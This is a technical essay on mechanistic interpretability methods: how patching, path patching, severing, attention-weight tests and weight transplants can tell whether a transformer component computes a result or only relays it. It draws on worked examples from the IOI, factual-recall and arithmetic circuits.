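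Heimersheim and Nanda say that most patching effects are roughly additive when measured in logits. The near-perfect match on subject–verb agreement and the small interactions in most of the medical models are consistent with this, but the IOI and greater-than results show that additivity can fail badly for the heads that matter most. Researchers who have noised a component can check whether additivity holds for it by also denoising it, which takes one extra run of the model per prompt pair.

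## What it means to compute rather than relay

A component's direct and indirect effects describe what its output does to the rest of the model, not how the component arrived at that output. For example, two small networks might each take two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and output 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. In both, the output is the value of component $D$.

| Network | What $C$ does | What $D$ does |
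|---|---|---|
| $D$ relays | Compares $x_1$ with $x_2$ | Copies $C$ |
| $D$ computes | Nothing | Compares $x_1$ with $x_2$ |

$D$ has the same value in both networks on every input, and the output depends on $D$ in the same way. A component's direct, indirect and total effects depend only on its clean and corrupted values and on how the rest of the model responds to them. So $D$ has the same effects in both networks, whichever inputs we compare.

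Direct and indirect effects show where a component's output goes, but not where the component gets its information or what function it applies to that information. To find out whether $D$ gets its information from $C$ or from the bits, we have to intervene on what $D$ reads, for example by path patching with $D$ as the receiver. Even if $D$ reads both bits, we still don't know whether it compares them, adds them or just passes them both on.

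A relay is a component that passes on information already in its input without deriving the task-relevant result itself. The components that Ahmad and colleagues call "relays" do not necessarily fit this definition.

### From effects to computation

A behaviour depends on the components that compute it, those that carry information to the computation, and those that carry the result to the output. Ablating any of these can destroy the behaviour, so a large total effect does not show that a component performs the computation.

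The residual stream is the extreme case of relaying. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* calls a full layer's output a causal bottleneck, because all the information in the model must pass through it. If we overwrite the stream after some layer, at every token position, with its value on the corrupted prompt, the rest of the model behaves exactly as it would on that prompt. In the earlier notation, $Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a')$, so noising the stream produces the total effect of the input. This is true at every depth, even just after the embedding, before any head or MLP has run, so a large total effect does not show where the model computes a capability.

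*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how attention brings a hidden variable into a form the model can put into words, found that a single head in layer 39 had about the same effect (0.0194) as the layer's whole attention block and the whole residual stream (both 0.0193). The study interprets this head as transporting information. It describes the head as sufficient but not uniquely necessary, because two other heads each had about half its effect.

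Components that supply only incidental information can matter too. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* gives the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it might make the model less likely to choose "is" over "are" after "dog", but this would reveal little about how the model matches verbs to subjects in general.

If researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation, an effect on the output doesn't even show that the component normally carries the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a direction can be a mixture of two unrelated ones. One differs between the prompts but doesn't influence the output, and the other could influence the output but normally doesn't vary with the information. Patching the mixture uses the difference in the first direction to change the activation along the second.

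A large direct effect doesn't show that a component computed the right answer rather than relayed it, because an earlier component might have derived the answer, or the part of it that matters. If the component raises the answer's logit without any later component in between, though, no later component can have derived the answer from what it wrote.

The name movers in the IOI circuit are a clear example of relaying. They have the largest positive direct effects of any heads, but they copy the name they attend to, and earlier heads largely determine which name that is. All three name movers have copy scores above 95%, meaning that they pass Wang and colleagues' copying test more than 95% of the time. When Wang and colleagues inverted both signals from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended to the subject and copied it instead.

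Wang and colleagues also used this account to construct prompts that cause the model to make errors. Between the two parts of the usual prompt, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject. The name movers can copy either name, so the errors suggest that the model could no longer use repetition to identify the right one. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand these errors, partly because the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second occurrence of the indirect object.

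A component with a purely indirect effect may do more than relay information. It may perform the hardest step of the task, even if later components turn its output into the answer. The duplicate token heads, for example, signal that "John" has occurred before, and where. Neither occurrence contains this information on its own. As far as anyone has found, these heads affect the answer only through later heads, but they perform the step that makes the task more than copying.

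An indirect effect isn't evidence that a component computes something either. The S-inhibition heads also work through later heads, but the position signal they write seems to be largely a copy of what the duplicate token and induction heads wrote at S2. The table gives an example of each combination. The neuron in the table comes from the invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize".

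| | Mainly copies | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Name movers | The neuron that responds to "Nobel" and "Peace" together |
| Indirect effect | Previous token heads | Duplicate token heads |

A component can also act through different routes on different prompts. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 help the model continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, but in the IOI task the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a position signal. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this second use works.

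### Selecting a position and copying from it

One objection to calling the name movers relays is that they select one name from the several they could read, and selecting is a computation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as "sophisticated routers", but also points out that the nonlinear steps in attention allow a form of selectivity, as activation functions do in MLPs.

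An attention head can be divided into a part that selects (its queries and keys) and a part that copies (its value and output matrices). If we hold the attention weights and the layer-norm scale fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input. The copy score tests only the copying part, because it is computed as if the head attended entirely to one name. A head with a high score could therefore use any rule to select that name.

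Suppose a name mover's query gives "Mary" and "John" equal attention scores when it receives nothing from the S-inhibition heads. If we ignore all other positions, the name mover attends to each name with a weight of 0.5 and copies both equally. If the S-inhibition heads then change the query so that the score for "John" falls by 2, the softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.88 and "John" 0.12. The name mover turns a difference in scores into a choice, but it needs the signal from the earlier heads to produce that difference. In the real model, Wang and colleagues found that the name and position signals account for the entire average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names.

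The objection is therefore partly right. A name mover does compute something, because it selects the name that best matches its query. But it doesn't work out which name occurs only once. Whether it "computes the answer" depends on whether we mean selecting the name or working out which one occurs only once.

The selecting part is not always the part that depends on earlier computation. In a duplicate token head, selecting is the main computation, because the head has to match the current token with an earlier one before it can copy that token's position. The copying part can also transform what it copies, as in the negative name movers, where it turns a name into an output that lowers that name's logit.

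The copy score shows that these heads can copy names, but not that they do nothing else. Wang and colleagues tested only names, using the residual stream after the first MLP, whereas the name movers read the stream in layers 9 and 10.

A component's type doesn't settle whether it computes or relays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual division, in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. This is a reasonable generalisation, but some attention heads, such as duplicate token heads, detect repetition, and some MLP neurons only amplify their input.

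### Three definitions of computing

We need a definition that doesn't depend on where a component's output goes. There are three plausible candidates:

- New result: the output contains a result that no single input contains.
- Combination: the effect of one input on the output depends on another input.
- Own weights: the component's own weights encode the capability.

For the first two, we have to specify what counts as an input. An MLP neuron reads a single vector from the residual stream, but that vector is a sum of contributions from many earlier components. If we treat everything a component reads as one input, no component can produce a new result, because its output can't contain information that its input lacks. We therefore have to count separate contributions, such as those from two heads or two token positions, as separate inputs.

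The new-result definition has a precise counterpart in research on complex systems. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) credits Langton with describing "information modification" in 1990 as an interaction between pieces of transmitted or stored information that changes one of them. In *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013) contrast modification with merely retrieving, moving or translating information from a single source. Their main examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. Patterns called gliders carry information across the grid, and when two gliders collide, their information interacts.

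Lizier and colleagues propose measuring modification by synergy, the information about a result that two sources provide only in combination. For a result $R$ and sources $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$\text{synergy} = I(R; S_1, S_2) - I(R; S_1) - I(R; S_2) + \text{redundancy}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that a source provides about $R$, and redundancy is the information about $R$ that each source provides on its own. If $R$ indicates whether two independent random bits differ, neither bit alone provides any information about $R$, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ bit. If $R$ is a copy of $S_1$, the synergy is $1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$.

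The difficulty is measuring redundancy. Suppose a component outputs the pair $(S_1, S_2)$ by placing two independent bits side by side. The most prominent measure at the time gave a redundancy of 1 bit, so the synergy would be $2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ bit. Comparing the bits gives the same synergy, although here the component only copies them. Other researchers proposed measures that give a redundancy of 0 for this example, which makes the synergy 0 as well. But *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) still reported that there were established measures for storing and transferring information, and none for modifying it.

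*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies related measures to attention heads. It compares the activity of pairs of heads as a model generates text, and separates information the heads combine from information they preserve from one step to the next. Heads associated with combining information were concentrated in the middle layers, while those associated with preserving it were more common in the outer layers. The measures average statistical relations between heads, so they don't show what function any single head applies to its inputs.

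The new-result definition also excludes some cases many people would call computing. A component that turns "Colosseum" into "Rome" needs only one source, because the landmark determines the city. Lizier and colleagues would count this as translation. But the model has to store the association somewhere, and a component that stores it in its weights seems to do more than relay information.

The combination definition is easier to test. If a component's output is $f(s_1, s_2)$, we change each input separately and then both together, and check whether

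$$f(s_1, s_2) - f(s'_1, s_2) - f(s_1, s'_2) + f(s'_1, s'_2) \neq 0.$$

This is the interaction from the previous section, applied to a component's inputs and output instead of the whole model's. It is zero if the component just adds its inputs, so such a component doesn't satisfy the combination definition even when the sum is a result that neither input contains.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for components that satisfy the own-weights definition. They argue that a component can seem critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, even if its own weights don't encode the capability. But every component's function is in its weights, including a head's ability to copy, so they compare two models with the same architecture and transplant weights into one from the other, which has had extra training in the capability. Their answer depends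 on which two models they compare. If a component has the same weights in both, the comparison can't show that the capability depends on it.

### Five test cases

The definitions give different answers for some simple cases:

| Case | New result | Combination | Own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | No | Yes for selecting, no for copying | Only the ability to select and copy |
| Amplifying neuron | No | Only if it has a threshold or similar nonlinearity | Only the amplification |
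| Gate | Not if the result is the value it lets through | Yes | The condition, but not the value |
| Residual stream as a bottleneck | No | No | It has no weights |
| One neuron in a spread-out computation | Usually not alone | Often | Part of the capability |

Amplifying neurons and gates are common in real models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified neurons in 12 models by comparing the directions they read with the direction they write. Each neuron in these models multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If we ignore biases and write $x$ for the normalised stream, a neuron in most of these models adds

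$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)\, w_{out},$$

where Swish is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. If $w_{out}$ points in much the same direction as $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$, the neuron strengthens what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze call this enrichment. In conditional enrichment, $w_{gate}$ points in an unrelated direction and acts as a gate. For example, such a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only if the model expects a verb. Neurons that enrich the stream dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers tended more towards removing what they detect.

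A neuron that only amplifies a single direction can still satisfy the combination definition. Suppose two heads write $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the direction the neuron detects, where each value is 1 if the head is active and 0 otherwise, and the neuron outputs $\max(0,\ s_1 + s_2 - 1.5)$. The output is 0 when only one head is active and 0.5 when both are, so the neuron responds only to the two heads together.

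We can't always tell from the weights alone whether a neuron amplifies or computes. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" may resemble an enrichment neuron, because related concepts can have similar directions. Such a neuron amplifies according to the geometry of its weights, but it also retrieves a fact. They also found neurons that write in a direction unlike either direction they read. These are better candidates for producing something new, although an earlier component may already have written the same information to the residual stream.

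Whether the residual stream computes or relays information depends on what we count as its input. The stream only passes on what each layer adds to it, but if we count the prompt as the input, the stream after layer 6 contains the results of everything the model has computed so far.

In the last case, the result may not appear in any single component. Two simple neurons are enough to detect whether two bits differ:

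$$\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1).$$

One neuron is active only when the bits are 1 and 0, and the other only when they are 0 and 1. Neither neuron's output alone is always enough to determine whether the bits differ, so that result exists only once the residual stream adds the two outputs. Each neuron satisfies the combination definition, even though the new result requires both.

*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated components of a model that transforms the syntax of sentences, and found that several heads contributed to each type of transformation and none was a bottleneck. MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. These shares don't measure how much of the computation MLPs and attention each perform, because a component that only relays information also has an effect.

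A component can contain a result without producing the behaviour. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) examined the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small. One of them reliably indicated "consensus breakdown", the state in which the MLP helps the model most. But the study concludes that the useful computation is distributed across the layer, and it compares removing this neuron to removing the display from a vote counter.

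No definition of "compute" gives a sensible answer in every case, but much of the disagreement disappears if we specify which result we mean and which inputs it is computed from. For example, duplicate token head 3.0 appears to use the tokens at two positions to compute whether a token has occurred before. Name mover 9.9 copies a name from the position that best matches its query. These descriptions are more informative than saying that either head does or doesn't "compute the task".

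### What the corrupted prompt reveals

Whether a component looks like a relay also depends on which inputs we change. Suppose $D$ compares two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If we keep $x_2$ at 0 and change only $x_1$, then $D$ always equals $x_1$, so it seems to copy that bit. If we flip both bits, $D$ doesn't change, so patching it has no effect. We have to vary the bits both separately and together to see that $D$ compares them.

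The IOI task has more than two properties that can vary. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different corrupted prompts can trace when the names in the clean prompt are "John and Mary ... John":

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob ... Alice | The names themselves |
| John and Mary ... Mary | The indirect object's name and position |
| Mary and John ... Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
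| John and Mary ... Alice | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob ... Charlie | All of these properties |

In "Alice and Bob ... Alice", a name still occurs twice and in the same positions, so the signal from the duplicate token heads should hardly change. This fits the small effect that Wang and colleagues found when they changed only the repeated name in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads. A researcher who used only such prompts would conclude that the heads that detect repetition barely matter.

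The choice of corrupted prompt can also help separate selecting from copying in a name mover. With "Alice and Bob ... Alice", the head should attend to the same position as before but copy a different name, so patching it mainly tests what it copies. With "John and Mary ... Alice", the first two names are unchanged but neither is repeated. The head therefore lacks the usual signal to favour "Mary", and patching it mainly tests what it selects.

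Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes of this kind for exploring a circuit, because they narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wider set of prompts that varies every property in the hypothesis. But even if we tried every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, we couldn't distinguish the two networks at the start of this section by measuring $D$, because each combination gives $D$ the same value in both networks. We would also have to change what $C$ passes to $D$ while keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed.

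## Experiments that separate computing from relaying

We can test whether $D$ copies $C$ or compares the two bits itself by restoring the bits while blocking $C$. The comparison gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. We start from a run on the corrupted bits, 0 and 0, and restore the clean bits, 1 and 0, but hold $C$ at its corrupted value of 0. The output stays at 0 if $D$ copies $C$ and becomes 1 if $D$ compares the bits itself.

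### Severing later layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

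They then restored the residual stream at a single token and layer. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring it at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. But the restored vector might already have contained "Seattle", or it might only have identified the Space Needle and left later layers to recall the city. To find out, Meng and colleagues severed the later MLPs at that token:

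1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what each MLP writes at the subject's last token.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, and restore the clean residual stream at layer $l$ at that token.
3. Hold the later MLPs at that token at their stored outputs, and let everything else respond.

If $h_l(a)$ is the clean stream at layer $l$ and $m(a')$ stands for the stored MLP outputs, the part of the effect that needs those MLPs is

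$$Y(a', h_l(a)) - Y(a', h_l(a), m(a')).$$

With the MLPs severed, restoring the stream at the lowest layers had almost no effect, but restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Severing the attention layers instead produced no such transition. This suggests that the early stream identifies the subject, and that the middle MLPs add something about it that the rest of the model needs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and again found that severing attention did not shift the curve of effects across layers.

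The experiment shows that the effect depends on the MLPs, but not that they recall the fact. An MLP that only amplified the city's name, or changed it into a form that later heads can read, would give the same result. The severed MLPs also keep writing the outputs they produced for a scrambled subject, which may push the model towards other answers. Holding them at their average outputs instead would show how much this affects the result.

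The test doesn't single out one MLP either, because it severs all the later ones at once. Restoring the output of any single MLP had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. These are averages, and some prompts differed. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word.

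Meng and colleagues also edited the weights of one middle MLP to give the model a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. A successful edit shows that the layer can supply a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store the fact equally well.

### Changing a head's inputs separately

Severing tests what happens after a component. To find out what the component itself does, we have to change its input. For an attention head, we can change either the values or the attention weights while holding the other fixed.

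In the earlier example, a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.88 and "John" a weight of 0.12. If copying a name with full weight adds 5 to its logit, the head contributes $5 \times (0.88 - 0.12) = 3.8$ to the logit difference. The table shows its contribution after each change.

| | Values from "Mary" and "John" | Values from "Alice" and "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3.8 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 |

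Replacing the head's values or equalizing its attention weights removes its whole contribution, but for different reasons. With new values, the head still attends to the right position but copies the wrong name. With equal weights, it copies both of the right names equally. Ordinary patching of the head's output can't distinguish these cases.

Holding a head's attention weights fixed is also informative because the head is then linear, apart from the layer-norm scale, so any combining it does beyond adding must come from those weights.

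### Operands and results in arithmetic

Arithmetic suits input-side tests well because different operands can have the same result. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used this to separate components that carry the operands from components that carry the result. They asked GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at one token with its output on a question with other operands. If $r'$ is the result of the original question and $r$ the result of the other one, their score is

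$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right],$$

where $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the same probability after it.

At the last token, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. Stolfo and colleagues then used only pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have an effect on these pairs, because the operands differ, while one that carries only the result should have none.

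The table shows how much of the total effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from those in the second half of the model at the last token.

| Pairs of questions | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result changes | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Result stays the same | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The attention layers behaved differently. In GPT-J, the pattern of effects across them hardly changed between the two settings, and layer 13 had the largest effect in both. We would expect this if attention carries the operands to the last token and the MLPs turn them into the result. When GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the prompt, the late MLPs' share was 8.7%, so a numerical answer alone doesn't explain why they matter.

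The scoring formula probably exaggerates the contrast. When $r = r'$, it reduces to $\frac{1}{2}(q + 1/q - 2)$, where $q$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A 10% rise in the probability then scores less than 0.005, whereas the same rise in $P(r)$ adds 0.05 when the results differ. Small effects therefore almost disappear, and MLPs with large effects get a larger share of the total. This is unlikely to explain a fall from 40% to 4%, and Stolfo and colleagues report that a measure based on log probabilities gave the same conclusions.

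A larger problem is that a component can carry the result without having computed it. Once one MLP has written the sum, any later component that copies it will pass the same test. Stolfo and colleagues also patched whole attention layers, so they could have missed individual heads that carry the sum.

GPT-J has such heads. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) sorted the model's important heads into operand heads, heads that carry the sum, and mixed heads. Path patching showed that operand head 14.13 writes mainly to MLPs, while head 24.10, which carries the sum, depends mainly on the output of earlier MLPs. Head 24.10 is therefore better described as a relay for the sum. Mixed head 18.10 is harder to classify because it reads from both MLPs and operand heads, so it may help produce the sum.

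*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the operands reach the last token in GPT-2 XL, but concluded that this is not enough for the model to solve the task. The transfer is also not always simple copying. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which splits attention into many small units, found a group of arithmetic units in Llama-3.1-8B that each fetch certain operands according to several unrelated heuristics, so what reaches the last token may already reflect some sorting of the numbers.

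### What one MLP reads and writes

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing the computation itself. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and looked for the month, the number and the answer in the residual stream at the last token.

For each of these, they trained a search to find a small set of directions that could be exchanged between prompts with the same effect as changing only that quantity. For example, if we take the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", the model should answer "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, exchanging either the month or the number worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while exchanging the answer now worked almost every time.

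So this MLP receives two separate quantities, and the answer first appears in its output. The month may still be present in the residual stream afterwards, but changing it no longer changes the model's output because the stream already contains the answer separately.

The MLP produces a sum that the model must still convert to a month. When Feucht and colleagues moved the MLP's answer from "six months after August" into ordinary addition prompts, the model tended to output 14, the sum of six and eight. Across month prompts, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Even when the model had answered the month prompt wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", moving the MLP's answer gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month, which an experiment that measured only its final answer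 would not have shown.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Groups of these neurons represent the sum by its position on circles of different lengths. The position on a circle of length 10 gives the last digit, and the position on a circle of length 2 gives whether the sum is even. The sum of two numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, so working out whether it is even means checking whether two bits differ, as $D$ did.

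This also makes the combination definition easy to apply. If we write even as 1 and odd as −1, the value for the sum is the product of the values for the operands. With both operands even in one prompt and both odd in the other, the interaction is

$$1 - (-1) - (-1) + 1 = 4.$$

A component that passed both operands on side by side would have an interaction of zero.

The result depends on directions found by training, which can pick out directions that change the output in ways the model doesn't normally use. Feucht and colleagues therefore also steered the model with directions learned only from addition prompts, and these changed its answers about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to make the signal ten times its usual size, and they think this suggests that these features alone may not fully override what later layers do.

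Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested when attention stops mattering by removing Llama-3-8B's attention layers from a chosen depth onwards while the model added numbers of up to three digits. At least 99.9% of the answers were correct when the removal started at layer 18, but almost none were when it started at layer 17. (Yan's text puts this boundary one layer earlier than the reported results do.) After the boundary, no further information has to come from other tokens, so if the operands have not yet been combined, the MLPs must combine them.

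Yan also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from another sum. From layer 17 on, this always produced the other sum's answer. But the replacement transfers the operands as well as any result the model has already computed, so it doesn't show which of these the stream contained.

### Transplanting weights

These experiments all change activations, which reflect everything that happened before them. Sun and colleagues instead transplanted a component's weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model. The input stayed the same, and the component computed its output from whatever the base model supplied.

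They studied instructions whose results are easy to check, such as writing everything in capital letters. To measure whether the base model had registered the instruction, they first averaged the difference in the fine-tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction. This gave a direction $v$ at one layer and position. They chose the layer at which adding $v$ to the base model best restored the behaviour. Let $F(\theta, x)$ be the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream there when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the prompt $x$. The score for component $c$ is

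$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\theta_{base}^{c}, x) - F(\theta_{base}, x)}{F(\theta_{ft}, x) - F(\theta_{base}, x)}\right],$$

where $\theta_{base}^{c}$ is the base model with only $c$'s weights replaced and $\theta_{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model. A score of 0 means that the transplant restored none of the instruction-following state, and 1 means that it restored all of it. For comparison, Sun and colleagues used the same formula for activation patching, replacing $c$'s activation instead of its weights.

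A two-step example shows how the methods differ. A neuron writes $w_1$, and a head copies that value scaled by $w_2$, so it writes $w_1 w_2$. We measure the head's output. In the fine-tuned model, both weights are 1. In the base model, either only $w_1$ is 0 or both weights are 0.

| What we replace in the base model | State if only $w_1$ changed | State if both changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 1 | 0 |
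| Head's activation | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron's weight | 1 | 0 |
| Head's weight | 0 | 0 |

If fine-tuning changed only the neuron, activation patching attributes the full effect to the head, even though the head only copies a signal, while the weight transplant attributes none of it to the head. But if fine-tuning changed both, transplanting either component's weights alone has no effect. A low weight-transplant score therefore doesn't show that a component's weights are unimportant.

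For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are a source of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into output.

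To check the link between the early neurons and the heads, they traced the inputs of the 20 heads that scored highest under activation patching. The neurons they found this way overlapped with those selected by weight patching by 35% on average across six instructions, and the overlap was similar in the two larger models they tested. This supports the proposed order, although some overlap is expected because both lists favour neurons whose weights changed in fine-tuning.

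Part of the order follows from the method, because Sun and colleagues classify components before the chosen layer as possible suppliers of the signal and later ones as part of its execution. The separation between early neurons and middle-layer heads is the stronger finding, since the definitions don't require it.

Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model by exact transplant took about 20 days of computing, while a gradient estimate took 28 seconds. However, the estimate's list of the 1,000 most important neurons shared only 49% with the exact list, compared with 80% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The estimate is therefore accurate enough to choose candidates for an exact test, but not to replace it.

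The method has other limits:

- It detects only what fine-tuning changed, so a component that kept its weights will score 0.
- For attention heads, it replaces only the query and output matrices, because several heads can share the same keys and values. It misses any change in those.
- It measures the return of one chosen direction, which is not the same as the behaviour. Of the instructions in the benchmark, only six gave a direction reliable enough to use.

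Sun and colleagues checked the behaviour separately by transplanting the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model. The model recovered a substantial part of its instruction following, and heads and neurons chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching.

### Where function-vector heads get the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) selected heads by their indirect effects alone, so their study shows what cannot be learned from such scores. Their prompts contained example pairs, such as a word and its antonym, followed by a new word. The model had to infer the task from the examples and apply it to the new word.

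They recorded each head's average output at the last token of these prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed the task, and inserted the stored average into the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ \text{head set to its average}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

This is a pure indirect effect, but with an average activation in place of a single clean one. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest scores across many tasks and summed their average outputs for each task to get what they call a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream at layer 9 raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples.

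The heads therefore write something that identifies the task. Todd and colleagues say the heads transport this information and that the vector triggers the task instead of performing it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so later layers must perform the task. But the scores don't show where the model infers the task. The inserted average comes from runs with intact examples, where components before the head could already have inferred the task. A head would therefore get the same score whether it inferred the task or copied it from those components. Todd and colleagues also scored only attention heads, and only at the last token, so they could not have found an MLP that inferred the task at one of the examples.

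If the shuffle only reorders the answers within a prompt, and we ignore position, a head that read only the tokens themselves would write the same sum before and after the shuffle, because the tokens are the same. To distinguish the two prompts, some component has to relate each answer to its own question. Either an earlier component has done this and stored the relation at the answer's position, or the head does it through its attention weights. The heads attend mainly to the examples' answers, which is consistent with both explanations.

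A fixed-pattern test could distinguish between these. We would run the shuffled prompt, keep the head's attention weights from that run, and replace its value vectors with those from the intact prompt. If the head's output still identifies the task, earlier components had already put that information into the value vectors. If the output identifies the task only after we also switch to the intact prompt's attention weights, then it matters which positions the head attends to. In that case, we would next find out which earlier components supply the queries and keys.

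The same question is open for images. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) scored heads in two models that process images and text, using examples of relations such as "above". Their corrupted prompts contained four examples, each with a different relation. A head that only averaged relations already inferred by earlier components would produce different outputs for four examples of "above" and for this mixture. It could therefore score highly without inferring any relation itself.

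### A sequence of tests for one component

Suppose we suspect that an MLP, $M$, computes whether a sum is even. Heads $H_1$ and $H_2$ carry the two operands to the last token, where $M$ can read them. $M$ writes 1 along some direction when the sum is even and −1 when it is odd. The clean prompt is "25 + 7 =".

**Does the output depend on $M$?** We noise and denoise $M$ using "24 + 7 =", whose sum is odd. If the model's preference for an even answer changes, $M$ carries relevant information, though it may have only copied it. If nothing changes, $M$ may still matter, because later components may have made up for the loss, so we repeat the test with those components frozen.

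**Does $M$ carry the operands or the result?** We replace $M$'s output with its output on "14 + 18 =", which has the same sum as the original prompt. If this has no effect, but using the output from "24 + 7 =" did, the relevant part of $M$'s output reflects the result. If it has an effect, $M$ also carries information about the operands.

**Does $M$ combine its inputs?** We change what $M$ receives from each head, first separately and then together, and record what $M$ writes. We hold every other component before $M$ at its value on the clean prompt, because otherwise an earlier MLP could compute the new result and pass it to $M$.

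| From $H_1$ | From $H_2$ | $M$ combines them | $M$ copies the result from an earlier MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| 24 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The third column shows that $M$ can derive the result from the operands. The fourth suggests that $M$ is a relay, and we should test the earlier MLPs in the same way. If $M$ responds to only one head, it may be passing on whether that operand is even. If $M$ were a head, we would repeat the test with its attention weights fixed, to see whether the combining happens in those weights.

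**Does the answer depend on $M$?** We run the model on "24 + 7 =", restore $H_1$ to its clean output, and hold $M$ at its corrupted value. If the preference for an even answer doesn't return, $H_1$'s effect on the answer depends on $M$. If it does return, another component can also compute the result, and $M$ is at most one of several that do.

**Are $M$'s own weights enough?** This test requires two models that differ in the ability, such as a base model that adds badly and a fine-tuned version that adds well. If transplanting $M$'s fine-tuned weights into the base model restores the signal for an even sum, the change in those weights is sufficient, given what the base model already supplies. If it doesn't, we learn little, because $M$'s weights may already have been right in the base model, or other components may need to change as well.

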